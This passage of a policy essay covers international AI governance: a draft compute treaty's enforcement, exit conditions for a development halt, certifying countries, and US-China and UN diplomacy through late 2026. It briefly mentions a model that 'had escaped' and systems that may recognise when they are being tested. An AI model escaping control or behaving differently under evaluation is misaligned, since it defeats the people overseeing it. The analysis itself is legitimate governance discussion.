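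The draft does restrict design in one place, by limiting training runs above 10^22 operations to techniques on an approved list. The list is mainly meant to help inspectors notice if someone has used the results of forbidden research, but it would also work as a design-based rule if the technical body left long-horizon rewards off it. This may even be better than a list of banned algorithms, because developers would need approval before using a new method. But the list would apply mostly to runs below 10^24 operations, so unless the technical body made an exception, a very large predictor of the kind Bengio wants would be illegal, just as a planner of that size would be.

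Enforcement is the least convincing part. A country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole Executive Council would have to consent, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its intelligence services to monitor the other instead. If a country was building superintelligence, the members would begin with measures such as sanctions and could go on to sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. A small country might take that threat seriously, but a strike by one nuclear power on another could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent.

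The draft may also be going out of date. It limits training but mostly leaves the use of existing models unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research. Scher and colleagues warned that if stronger models arrived before a treaty did, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, which would be far more intrusive. The coding agents of late 2026 are much closer to being able to do such research. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither government has the will to sign this kind of treaty, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

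### How an agreement would end

Governments will be slower to accept a halt if they can't see how it would end. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The terms mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

Finke considers several conditions for raising the limit on computing power in an AI agreement. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because systems within the limit may be harmless while the next ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate guide, but experts don't agree on how much progress is enough.

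Finke would therefore start the restrictions at once and settle the exit conditions later. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what had to be true before development could resume. If the members couldn't accept the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is based on the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre, and is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

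The five-year limit is a realistic offer to a nervous government, but it weakens the halt. A state that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. If both sides expect a race in year six, they have good reason to stockpile chips in year five, and each will see the other doing it. In the model, q falls as the end date approaches. An agreement that continued until both sides agreed to relax it would be more stable, but fewer states would sign it.

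Finke notes that a rule that targeted the danger exactly, rather than through a proxy, would not need exit conditions. Cohen's proposal comes closer to that than a compute limit does, since it would let developers scale up safer designs without permission. It would still need an exit condition for when researchers can tell safe planners from dangerous ones.

### Certifying countries

A weaker approach would not need a comprehensive deal between rival states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them. It would audit governments and leave them to regulate their own companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling AI chips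 to those countries. International bodies already audit countries in a similar way for aviation safety and controls on money laundering.

Certifying countries would suit a design-based rule in one respect, because a national regulator can find out how a company trained its models much more easily than foreign inspectors can. The international body would only have to check that each country had a ban on long-horizon planners, competent staff and a record of enforcing the ban. Countries would have a commercial reason to join, and a group of them could begin without waiting for the United States and China.

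The two countries with the largest AI industries also have the most economic power to resist a trade restriction. As AI spreads into ordinary work, customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods it had helped to make. Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes military AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army built the forbidden system. Certification could stop careless companies in many countries, but it would do little about a race between the two leading countries.

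### Diplomacy up to December 2026

In early 2025, governments were far from adopting any of these plans. At the Paris summit in February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. In August, the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel that later warned about unravelling safeguards.

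In September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

Xi was in Washington the same week. He and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

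The American statement calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American name therefore doesn't show that the talks will cover the systems Cohen fears. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

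Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement does not cover what either country may build, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendations without studying them would arguably satisfy it.

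The incident channel could matter more than its modest terms suggest. If one government promptly told the other that a model had escaped, both would have the same evidence about p, and each would learn something about the other's honesty. The channel would have neither benefit if governments used it only to report incidents that were already in the newspapers.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement does little to restrain the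 states and companies most able to race.

After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to write a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted a non-binding agreement after five years, and Russia also resisted binding rules. These weapons already exist and their effects are visible, so the slow progress is a poor sign for a treaty about a danger that many governments still doubt.

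Two days later Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep people in control of the technology (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). His appeal doesn't oblige any government to meet that deadline.

None of these texts, as published or reported, specifies a kind of algorithm, a planning horizon or a way of training. The Geneva talks and the Shenzhen understanding concern the use of AI in war, and the plans for testing concern what models can do. Cohen's idea would most naturally come up in the exchange on testing, since the two governments would have to discuss what a passed test proves about a system that may recognise that it is being tested. They could also tell each other what their largest training runs reward, and over what horizon, without first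 agreeing to ban anything, though neither has publicly proposed this.
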